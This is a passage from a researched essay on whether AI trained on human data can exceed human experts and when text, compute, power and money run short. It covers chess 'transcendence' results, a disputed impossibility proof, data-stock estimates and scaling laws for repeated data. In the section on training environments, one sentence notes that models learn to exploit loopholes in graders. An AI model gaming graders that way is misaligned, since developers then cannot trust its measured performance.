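Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the question into a theorem and then tested it on chess. They use "transcendence" for a case in which a model trained on the output of several experts scores higher than the best of them. In their basic setting, k experts answer questions, and each question goes to an expert chosen at random. A model with unlimited data learns the average of the experts' answer probabilities. If it answers by drawing from those probabilities, its expected score is

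R(model) = [R(expert 1) + … + R(expert k)] / k

In this setting, the model never beats the best expert because an average can't exceed its largest value, so the argument for a cap is correct.

A model trained on experts' answers can outperform the best of those experts, depending on how it chooses among possible answers. A setting called temperature controls this choice. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each answer as often as its learned probabilities dictate. As the temperature approaches 0, it almost always picks the most probable answer. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low enough temperature makes the model better than its best expert if and only if always choosing the most probable answer would also make it better.

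Suppose a chess position has one good move and four bad ones, and each player in the training set chooses the good move 40 per cent of the time and each bad move 15 per cent of the time. A model at temperature 1 also chooses the good move 40 per cent of the time. Near temperature 0 it chooses the good move every time, because that is the most common one. But if 45 per cent of the players choose the same bad move, a model near temperature 0 always chooses it too, and does worse than the people it learned from. The method works when good answers are more common than any particular bad one, so people's errors have to differ. Zhang and colleagues proved that it works with a single expert who sometimes answers at random, and with several specialists who each answer well in their own area and guess elsewhere, as long as the test covers at least two of those areas.

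Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games from an archive of about a billion played on Lichess, a free chess site, between January and October 2023. The training data recorded each game as a string of characters giving the moves and the result, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated below 1000, another from those below 1300 and a third from those below 1500. They then had each model play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

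At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, though Zhang and colleagues elsewhere put the weaker of the two at about 1450. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's average estimate of its chance of winning only from 37.8 to just under 40 per cent, but in some positions the gain was over 5 percentage points. The model played the move Stockfish rated best 30 per cent of the time, up from 23. The concentration of gains in a few positions fits the way weak players lose, by playing sensibly for a while and then making one serious blunder.

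Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because the players it learned from made moves that were too similar to one another. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who does the same. The variety of moves did fall as the rating limit rose, but they could measure it only in positions that came up often, mostly openings and endgames, so the explanation is plausible but not firmly established.

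If this explanation is right, averaging stops helping as the teachers improve. In this experiment it stopped helping at the level of a moderate amateur, far below the programs that use search or self-play. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts. Their result disproves the general claim that an imitator can't surpass its sources, but their model did so by only a few hundred rating points.

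### Selecting and combining knowledge

The original theorem assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer any question, which is unrealistic, since lawyers comment on law more often than chemists do. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) drops that assumption and distinguishes three ways a model can surpass its sources. In "skill denoising", the model averages out its sources' errors, as in the chess experiment. In "skill selection", it gives the answer of whichever source knows the subject. In "skill generalization", it combines the sources' knowledge to answer a question that none of them could.

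To test them, Abreu and colleagues invented a world of people, places and facts, so that no model could already know the answers. They trained language models on paragraphs about this world written by simulated experts, who each held some true and some false beliefs. When 100 experts were each right about only 20 per cent of the facts, but wrong in different ways, a model trained on their paragraphs got more than 80 per cent right.

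Selection worked even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it improved as the experts kept more closely to their own subjects. Abreu and colleagues also proved, for two experts, that a model can outperform both only if, on average, each is more likely to write on questions where they are the better of the two. Selection can work even where most people share a misconception, provided those people seldom write about it, because it does not depend on people making different errors.

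Combining knowledge was much harder. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a novel and another knows where that writer was born. To name the birthplace of the novel's author, a model has to combine the two facts. A model with a billion parameters had learned nearly all the single facts and had been trained on 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. On questions that required facts from two experts, it scored 34 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a baseline that used simple statistical shortcuts. Rewording the training paragraphs in different ways raised the model's score only to 37 per cent.

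Allowing the model to write down the intermediate answer (here, the novelist's name) before giving the final one raised its score above 60 per cent, since it then had two easy questions instead of one hard one. In preliminary tests, using a larger model helped little. This is what one would expect if the weakness came from the limits of one method rather than a hard ceiling. However, the facts were artificial, the models were small, and joining two facts is much simpler than joining two scientific fields.

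### What nobody has observed

Averaging, selecting and combining all rely on what people have already recorded. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover "skill discovery", and many sceptics think human data is not enough for it. If two theories of a disease agree with every existing record, better prediction of those records won't reveal which is true. Someone has to run a trial for which the theories predict different results. On this view, to learn what nobody could teach it, a system must be able to try things and find out whether they worked, and a collection of text doesn't let it do either.

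The point is correct, but it applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. Existing records can contain patterns that nobody has noticed. Cunningham cites research going back to the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas, using a few cues about each case, made better clinical judgements than experts did. The experts in those studies had the observations but used them less well. A mathematical proof also needs no new observation, only a valid argument from accepted premises. Where an experiment is necessary, developers can let a system run one in a simulation or a laboratory. The need for new observations limits what a model can gain from pretraining on human text, but the hypothesis's fourth claim has to rule out every other source of learning as well.

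General intelligence does not require making discoveries, since most people count as generally intelligent without ever finding out anything new to humanity. But they constantly observe things that are new to them, for instance when they start work in an unfamiliar office. If AGI has to learn a job that way, it will need fresh experience long before it reaches the frontier of science.

### A claimed proof of impossibility

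All these arguments assume that learning from human data can at least bring a system close to human level. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that such learning cannot do this in any realistic amount of time. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person is possible in principle, but they claim that nobody could find it by learning from examples.

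They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can take as many error-free samples as she likes of human behaviour in different situations, and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She knows that a suitable program exists and fits in her computer's memory. The program only has to behave as a person might slightly more often than random choice would, and her method only has to find such a program some of the time. The program's advantage over chance may shrink as n, the length of the description of a situation, grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

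The proof links Dr. Ingenia's task to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives sample inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some small, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to decide which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could run it on the labelled samples several times and test the best resulting program on new ones. If that program beat chance, the perfect case would be true, and if not, the other would be. Her method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

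"Intractable" means the work grows explosively with the size of the problem. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a thousand when n is 10 and more than 10³⁰ when n is 100. Strictly, the result is that the task is NP-hard. Almost all computer scientists believe NP-hard problems have no fast solution, but nobody has proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of it. They call existing systems "decoys" whose likeness to people disappears under rigorous testing.

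Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the same proof would rule out things computers already do. The mathematics stays the same if one replaces "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. Learning to label those photographs would then be intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which is trivial.

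Guerzhoy traces the error to a single symbol, D, which stands for the source of the samples. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as human behaviour, but their proof lets it be any source that a computer can sample efficiently. That includes sources nobody could learn to predict, such as ones that generate their answers with a cryptographic hash. Human behaviour has far more structure. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people look at have regular patterns. The theorem therefore establishes that no method can learn *every* efficiently sampled source, which computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s.

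Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound, reasoning that real engineers must face a harder problem than Dr. Ingenia, who was given ideal conditions. Guerzhoy answers that they made her task easier in some respects but may have made it harder in another, by requiring her method to work whatever the source. He compares this to the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, which is NP-hard in general but easy when no condition involves more than two values. Anyone who says that a particular version of the problem is hard therefore has to show that it is one of the hard ones.

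To repair the proof, someone would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that learning it is intractable. Alternatively, they could find a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms, for instance, and some algorithms are impossible to infer from their inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy doubts that this would work. People have little working memory and usually need pen and paper for long calculations. If the training data includes their notes, learning may become much easier. If it leaves them out, the task starts to resemble predicting messages encrypted with a secret key, and failure at that would be of little interest.

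A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of every learning method to favour some patterns over others. The network that learned ImageNet had a design well suited to photographs. There may be no design equally well suited to general intelligence, or one may exist that nobody will find, but neither has been proved. Guerzhoy does not claim that learning human-like behaviour is feasible, either.

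His objection defeats the theorem as an argument about AGI. Van Rooij and colleagues also hold that existing systems miss even Dr. Ingenia's low target, which is hard to accept. They define chance as the share of all possible behaviours that would be appropriate in a situation. A random string of characters almost never forms a sensible reply to a question, while current chatbots reply sensibly to most questions. The theorem concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so no performance at one level of complexity could refute it. For the same reason, the theorem cannot predict how well a particular network will learn from a particular body of text.

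A worst-case proof can show that no learner succeeds on everything. To prove that AI must stop short of general intelligence, someone would also have to show that general intelligence depends on unlearnable patterns. A well-chosen password is one such pattern, but people can be intelligent without being able to guess one another's passwords.

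## How much data and compute there is

Even a method that could in principle learn everything people know would need enough text and enough chips to process it. Researchers have roughly estimated how much of each there is, and these estimates are relevant to the hypothesis's first claim and to the corresponding claim about compute.

### Counting the world's text

Most discussions of a data wall go back to one estimate from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) tried to count all the public, human-written text that developers could train on. They revised the method in 2024, and the steps below follow the revised version.

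They started from Google's index, which they estimated at about 250 billion web pages, though the true number could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. They took the length of a page from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that most open training sets draw on. Its average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives some 440 trillion tokens in total. Because every input is uncertain, they ran the calculation many times with different values. The median was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

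Much of this text is useless for training. They cite one team that filtered out about 30 per cent of its web text and another that got its best results after discarding 90 per cent. They therefore assumed that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of the text left after removing duplicates.

Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted for repeated use, because a model can learn more by training on the same text several times, though it learns less from each additional pass. An earlier study had estimated the maximum gain from repetition at 3 to 15 times the original text. They lowered the upper figure to 5 because a larger gain would require an impractical number of passes.

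If developers keep a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and repeating them triples the effective amount, the stock is 510 × 0.2 × 3, or about 306 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's summary of the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues) gives 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continue, language models will use the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032 (an 80 per cent interval).

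The 300 trillion includes repeats. In the example, it represents only about 100 trillion different tokens, which is the better number to compare with published training sets. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) reports that a year later Alibaba's Qwen 3 used 36 trillion and Meta's Llama 4 Scout used 40 trillion. This growth is close to the trend Villalobos and colleagues had measured, about 2.4-fold a year for the largest training sets. If few of those tokens are repeats, developers had already used more than a third of the good public text by 2025. The evidence comes mostly from open models, because OpenAI and Google did not publish the training set sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

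Villalobos and colleagues expect the indexed web to grow by at most 10 per cent a year, so new writing adds relatively little. To check their figure for the web's size, they also used the number of internet users to estimate how much text people upload. They estimated between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens for 2024, and about 3,100 trillion for everything ever uploaded. That total includes closed platforms and private messages, so it is an upper limit on the size of the indexed web.

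The 2022 version estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and predicted that developers would use it all by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues later raised the estimate for two reasons. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to train better models than collections of books and papers did, which made the estimated stock about five times larger. Training on the same text several times also did little harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

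Supporters of scaling can fairly cite this as a predicted limit that failed, since Llama 3 alone used more text than the first version had counted as high-quality. But there is less room for the same mistake in the new count, which is based on the whole indexed web and the assumption that at least a tenth of it is usable. Even if a discovery made every page useful, the stock would grow at most tenfold.

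### When one training run would need all of it

A training run's compute in FLOP is 6 × parameters × tokens, and by Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. A run on 300 trillion tokens would therefore suit a model with 15 trillion parameters and take 6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion, or 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 54 times the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used in the largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4.

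Epoch AI finds that compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval from fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, compute grows by a factor of 54 in about two and a half years. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so a training run would need the whole stock around the start of 2028. The date would be late spring 2028 with fourfold growth and autumn 2027 with sixfold growth. Villalobos and colleagues also give 2028 as their median year, although they estimate the stock at about 400 trillion tokens and the run at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

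The date depends only weakly on the token count. A larger training set also needs a larger model, so ten times the text supports a hundred times the compute, and compute growing fivefold a year increases that much in under three years. The date is around September 2026 with 100 trillion tokens and the middle of 2029 with 1,000 trillion. A tenfold uncertainty in either text or method therefore still gives a fairly narrow range of dates, as long as compute keeps growing at this rate.

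Developers may also want far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Many recent models are sparse, so each token passes through only some of the model's parameters. This saves compute, but it also makes it efficient to train on more text. In measurements that Nesov cites, a model that uses one-eighth of its parameters for each token needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, which uses all of them. A model that uses one in 32, as DeepSeek-V3 does, needs about six times as many. Nesov starts from 40 tokens per parameter rather than 20, because Meta found that ratio best for its largest Llama 3 model, and multiplying by six gives 240 tokens per active parameter.

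Developers also have a commercial reason to train on more text. A small model costs less each time a customer uses it, so they often train one on more text than would be efficient if training were the only cost. Meta trained the Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on about ten times the Chinchilla ratio of text to parameters. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers would use the whole stock by 2027 if they trained at five times the ratio, and by 2025 at a hundred times. Developers exceed the ratio less with their largest models, because the extra training costs more.

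The table applies the same arithmetic to each case, starting from Grok 4 and assuming fivefold growth.

| Type of model | Tokens per active parameter | Compute that uses 300 trillion tokens | Multiple of Grok 4 | Years after Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Chinchilla ratio | 20 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 54 | 2.5 |
| Sparse, one-eighth active | 60 | 9.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 18 | 1.8 |
| Dense, five times the Chinchilla ratio | 100 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 11 | 1.5 |
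| Sparse, 1 part in 32 active | 120 | 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 9 | 1.4 |
| Sparse, 1 part in 32 active, with Nesov's base of 40 | 240 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.5 | 0.9 |

The date in the last row, mid-2026, has already passed. But the dates in the table apply only if pretraining takes its full share of the growth in compute, and it may not. Each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that trend, but OpenAI broke with it. If half of a run's compute goes to reinforcement learning, which uses little web text, the dates become about five months later.

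When the text runs out, developers can still improve a model by making it larger. Using the Chinchilla formula, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring as much improvement, before performance levels off, as increasing compute up to a hundredfold would with enough text. This would be expensive, because the model would be larger than is efficient to train or use.

### What the count leaves out

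Video is the largest public source outside text. Villalobos and colleagues treat one image, or one second of video, as equal to about 30 tokens, which gives 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. Adding these to the raw text would make the stock about four times larger. If models learned as much from a token of video as from a token of text, the larger stock would delay the data wall by less than two years. They conclude that images and video can't prevent a shortage.

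This conclusion depends heavily on the rate of 30 tokens a second. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, counted raw visual data instead. According to a December 2024 feature in Nature, he calculated that a person would need 170,000 years to read the 10 trillion tokens used to train a large model, but that a four-year-old has already taken in 50 times as much data by looking at things. However, counting tokens or bytes doesn't measure how much a system can learn from the extra data, which is what matters for the hypothesis.

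Private text could add more. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging services such as WhatsApp hold a similar amount. Using all of it would postpone running out of data by about a year and a half. But much of it is low quality, training on it would seriously violate users' privacy, and it is split among rival companies. Scientific records, especially genetic sequences, are also growing quickly, but Villalobos told Nature that he was "not very hopeful" about their value for language models.

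Some of what workers need to know is not recorded anywhere. In *A Stargate for Data*, the AI researcher Will DePue calls this the dark matter of the internet. It includes unwritten procedures, habits of judgement and other things that people know but never publish. He thinks current models would be as good at accounting or legal advice as they are at programming if developers had equally complete data for those fields. If he is right, a total in the hundreds of trillions can still include almost no text on how a particular insurance office handles a disputed claim.

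Paying people to write more would not fix the overall shortage. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That would less than double the amount of unique text already available.

### Blocks and lawsuits

Website owners have begun to restrict the supply of text for training AI. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits AI datasets, examined the best and most heavily used web sources in three training sets. Site owners restricted automated collection of less than 3 per cent of the tokens from these sources in 2023, and 20 to 33 per cent by 2024, according to Nature.

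By the arithmetic above, losing a third of all text would bring the data wall forward by only about six months. The practical effect could be larger, because these owners control some of the best text and a block also cuts off whatever they publish in future. But blocking a site doesn't affect copies that developers made earlier.

Copyright claims could apply to those copies. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and eight other American newspapers filed a similar suit in April 2024. AI companies reply that the legal doctrine of fair use allows a model to learn from public text as a person does. If courts ruled that the companies must pay, the constraint would become the price of text rather than a shortage of it, and large companies could afford that price more easily than universities. Shayne Longpre, who leads the Data Provenance Initiative, expected academics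 to suffer most.

### Buying data to order

Developers already pay for data that the internet does not provide. DePue estimates that they spend about $7 billion a year on outside suppliers, not counting in-house work, and predicts more than $100 billion a year by 2030. He does not show how he reached either figure.

Part of the money goes to environments for reinforcement learning, which are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, where a model can act. Each environment comes with tasks, such as making a table of revenue by region, and a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies, cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

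They found that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, so $1 billion would buy between half a million and five million tasks if all of it were spent on them. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. A developer who wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

Unlike a page of text, a training task stops being useful as models improve. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, because every attempt gets the same result. Several interviewees wanted models to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time at the start. One said that a developer might drop a task once the success rate reached about 70 per cent. Developers therefore keep needing harder tasks, which fewer experts can design.

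Quality limits the supply of training tasks more than money does. If a grader has a loophole, a model learns to exploit it, and closing such gaps takes many rounds of testing. Interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Poor tasks also waste compute. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimates that each task uses about $2,400 of compute in training, which is more than most tasks cost to buy.

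DePue believes that data has become the main constraint and will determine how fast AI can take over different kinds of work. Spending does not yet support this. Villalobos and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies spent far more on compute than on data, and said they would expect this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Companies still spend more on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than DePue's estimate for the whole data market in a year. But spending on data might also be low because companies can't find enough good data to buy, as the interviews suggest, so the comparison weakens DePue's claim without refuting it.

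### Chips and time

Nvidia's H100 chip, which analysts use as a common unit, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and Nesov assumes that a large run achieves 40 per cent of this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40 per cent of peak, that many chips would take about fifteen months to complete the run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP that uses all the text. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold in 2026, which would shorten the run to under four months.

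No company gives all its chips to one training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs behind released models took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures were about 12 and 23 per cent. Most of the rest went on experiments, machine-written data and unreleased models. A company could give one enormous run a larger share, but it would have to cut back on the experiments that show how to do such a run well.

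Longer training runs have supplied about a third of past growth in training compute, and that source of growth is nearly exhausted. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. On current trends, runs will reach that length around May 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. A run would need the whole stock of text around March 2028, only about two months later than with continued fivefold growth.

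OpenAI and Anthropic have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue for long. Together they used 15 to 20 per cent of working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start with 20 per cent, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's total grows threefold, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply.

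The supply of AI computing power is growing quickly, but more slowly than the computing power of the largest laboratories has grown. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes most advanced AI chips, announced plans to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that the company's customers were still asking for more.

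Training also competes with serving customers for chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that if the world's newest Nvidia chips all ran Kimi K2.6, a leading open model, they could produce about 20 billion tokens of text a second for short requests, but only 500 million when each request includes a very long document or program. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold.

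Those demand figures are rough, because Epoch AI does not know how large the models behind them are and because better methods let smaller models take over much of the work. Epoch's later measure, published in November 2026, showed that capacity for serving AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold. Such a shortage would raise prices and could leave fewer chips for training, although the same customers' spending also funds new ones.

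### Power and delays inside the cluster

In an April 2025 paper, Epoch AI considered electricity the hardest requirement to meet for future AI supercomputers. Epoch projected that the leading one in June 2030 would use 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial site uses.

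Companies could spread a training run over several sites so that no single site needs as much power. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that the company expects more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. If OpenAI gets that much, total power will be less of a problem than connecting distant sites well enough to train one model.

Even within one site, chips spend part of each training step waiting to exchange results, because the next step depends on them. Adding chips gives each one less calculation to do per step but does not shorten the exchange as much. Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) finds that this delay limits training beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and creates a "latency wall" at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The lower figure is close to the size of the run that would use up the text. Developers might get past both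 limits by processing many more tokens in each step, so that a run needs fewer steps.

### Money

The Information argues that money is already the main constraint, with capital harder to get than compute, but Epoch AI disagrees. The Information cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. The total investment could approach $7 trillion.

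In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion expansion plan, when its annual revenue was running below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans connected with the plan. Investors lent $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic, and another $15.2 billion for five data centres.

Anthropic's suppliers made most of this borrowing possible by promising to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. The chipmaker Broadcom backs $30 billion of the chip loans, most of which pay 5.75 per cent interest. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5 per cent. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the first limit in the near term, and that sites with permits and a large power connection are scarcer. The loans are good evidence that a laboratory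 can borrow several times its revenue, but much weaker evidence that one could raise the trillions The Information discusses, since suppliers can't guarantee ever larger loans indefinitely.

The growth rate is the bigger problem. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading laboratories can no longer increase their share of total compute, total investment would have to more than double each year to keep their compute growing fourfold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would exceed $4 trillion in 2029, or nearly 4 per cent of current world output. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

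### Which limit comes first

In a 2024 report, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, given the limits on power, chips, data and communication between chips. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by then. The Decoder reports that power and chip production were the biggest obstacles.

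At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would need about 820 trillion tokens, nearly three times Epoch AI's own central estimate of the text available. If compute grew fourfold a year, developers would run out of text about 17 months before they had enough compute for the run. A run of that size would therefore be worth its cost only if the supply of text is near the top of the estimated range, or if developers find something else to train on.

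Nesov also expects text to run short before money does. He estimates that the data centre OpenAI planned to use in Abilene, Texas, could train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. A very sparse model trained with that much compute would ideally use 400 trillion tokens. Its successor in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion, which might mean training on the same 100 trillion tokens 14 times. He thinks developers would probably use the compute for something else, such as training on video.

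He expects spending to reach its limit soon afterwards. Computing power grew 160-fold, or about 3.55-fold a year, from the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 to the one in Abilene, and much of that growth came from bigger budgets. At the same pace, the leading cluster would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which he considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he does not expect unless AI becomes far more valuable. If budgets stopped growing, computing power would grow only as computing got cheaper, at about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase he projects between 2022 and 2028 would then take until around 2050.

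One reader replied that expanding chip production and better designs could still deliver about 1.56-fold growth a year, which would shorten those 22 years to about 17. The outcome depends more on whether AI earns enough to justify the budgets, and the evidence on that has changed since Nesov wrote. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is still far too little to pay for a $770 billion cluster, but it makes the $140 billion one more plausible.

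Even if spending leveled off, companies would still add chips each year and the chips would keep improving, so Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a wall in 2029. Another of Nesov's readers thought progress would not clearly slow until 2031 or 2032, because developers need two or three years to learn how to use a much larger cluster.

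## Experiments with limited text and machine-written text

If developers run out of new text before they run out of chips and money, they will have compute to spare. Researchers can already recreate that situation by training models on a small, fixed collection of text with far more compute than they would normally use for that amount. These experiments test the hypothesis's second claim, that performance levels off once usable data stops growing. Related experiments test whether models can enlarge the collection by writing text themselves.

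### Reading the same text again

The simplest use for spare compute is to train on the same text several times. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over the data. In one set of runs, they held model size and compute constant and varied only the number of different tokens. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one of the same size trained on 178 billion tokens once. In a separate test on 19 language tasks, up to about four passes made no significant difference to the scores, but more passes lowered them.

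Muennighoff and colleagues used their runs to fit a formula for effective data, the amount of new text that would be as useful as the repeated text. They assumed that each pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before it. To a close approximation, this gives

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here D′ is the effective data, U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. The best fit was R* ≈ 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6 per cent less than the last. Four passes (R = 3) then count as about 3.7U, 16 passes as 10.6U and 64 passes as 16.1U. The limit is about 16.4U, however many passes are made. Training repeatedly on 100 billion tokens could therefore never be worth more than a single pass over 1.64 trillion new ones.

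Effective data replaces D in the Chinchilla formula, where the data term shrinks slowly as D grows. Muennighoff and colleagues used an exponent of about 0.35, so even the full 16.4-fold gain divides that term by only about 2.7.

The formula sets a hard ceiling on what repetition can achieve because it assumes that the value of each pass decays at a constant rate. When fitting it, Muennighoff and colleagues also left out some runs in which too much training made the loss worse, because the formula allows the loss to level off but never to rise. They suspected that better regularization (techniques that discourage a model from memorising its training text) would prevent the rise.

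"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" also found that models can learn much more from a text than they do in normal training. For 100 million tokens, the usual rule recommends one pass with a model of about 7 million parameters. Using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes cut the loss by more than half, but took about 7,000 times the compute. Replacing half the ordinary text with Python did not lower scores on language tasks, so a developer short of English text could double the collection with code and then train on it four times.

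### When repetition does harm

Lovelace and colleagues built the harm from overfitting into the law itself. They trained hundreds of models, with up to a billion parameters, for up to 16 passes over collections of 50 million to 6 billion tokens. The simplest version of their law is

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/(U × (1 + R))ᵇ + P × R × N/U

The data term treats repeated tokens as new. The last term adds a penalty that grows with the number of repeats, R, and with the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens, N/U, because a large model can memorise a small text more easily. P measures how badly a given training recipe overfits. In a more detailed version, each extra pass over the data adds a larger penalty than the one before.

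Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes over the data than Muennighoff and colleagues, who had recommended spending most extra compute on more passes. They used each group's scaling law to choose a model for 500 million tokens of text and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of compute, then trained both models. Muennighoff's law gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, and that model reached a perplexity of 19.3. (Perplexity is e raised to the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) The new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model reached 17.7.

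Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the older study's basic coefficients, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from DeepMind's runs. Those coefficients explained only 71 per cent of the variation in the study's own single-pass results. After Lovelace and colleagues refitted the coefficients to those results, the figure rose to 99 per cent, and the apparent penalty for using a large model almost vanished.

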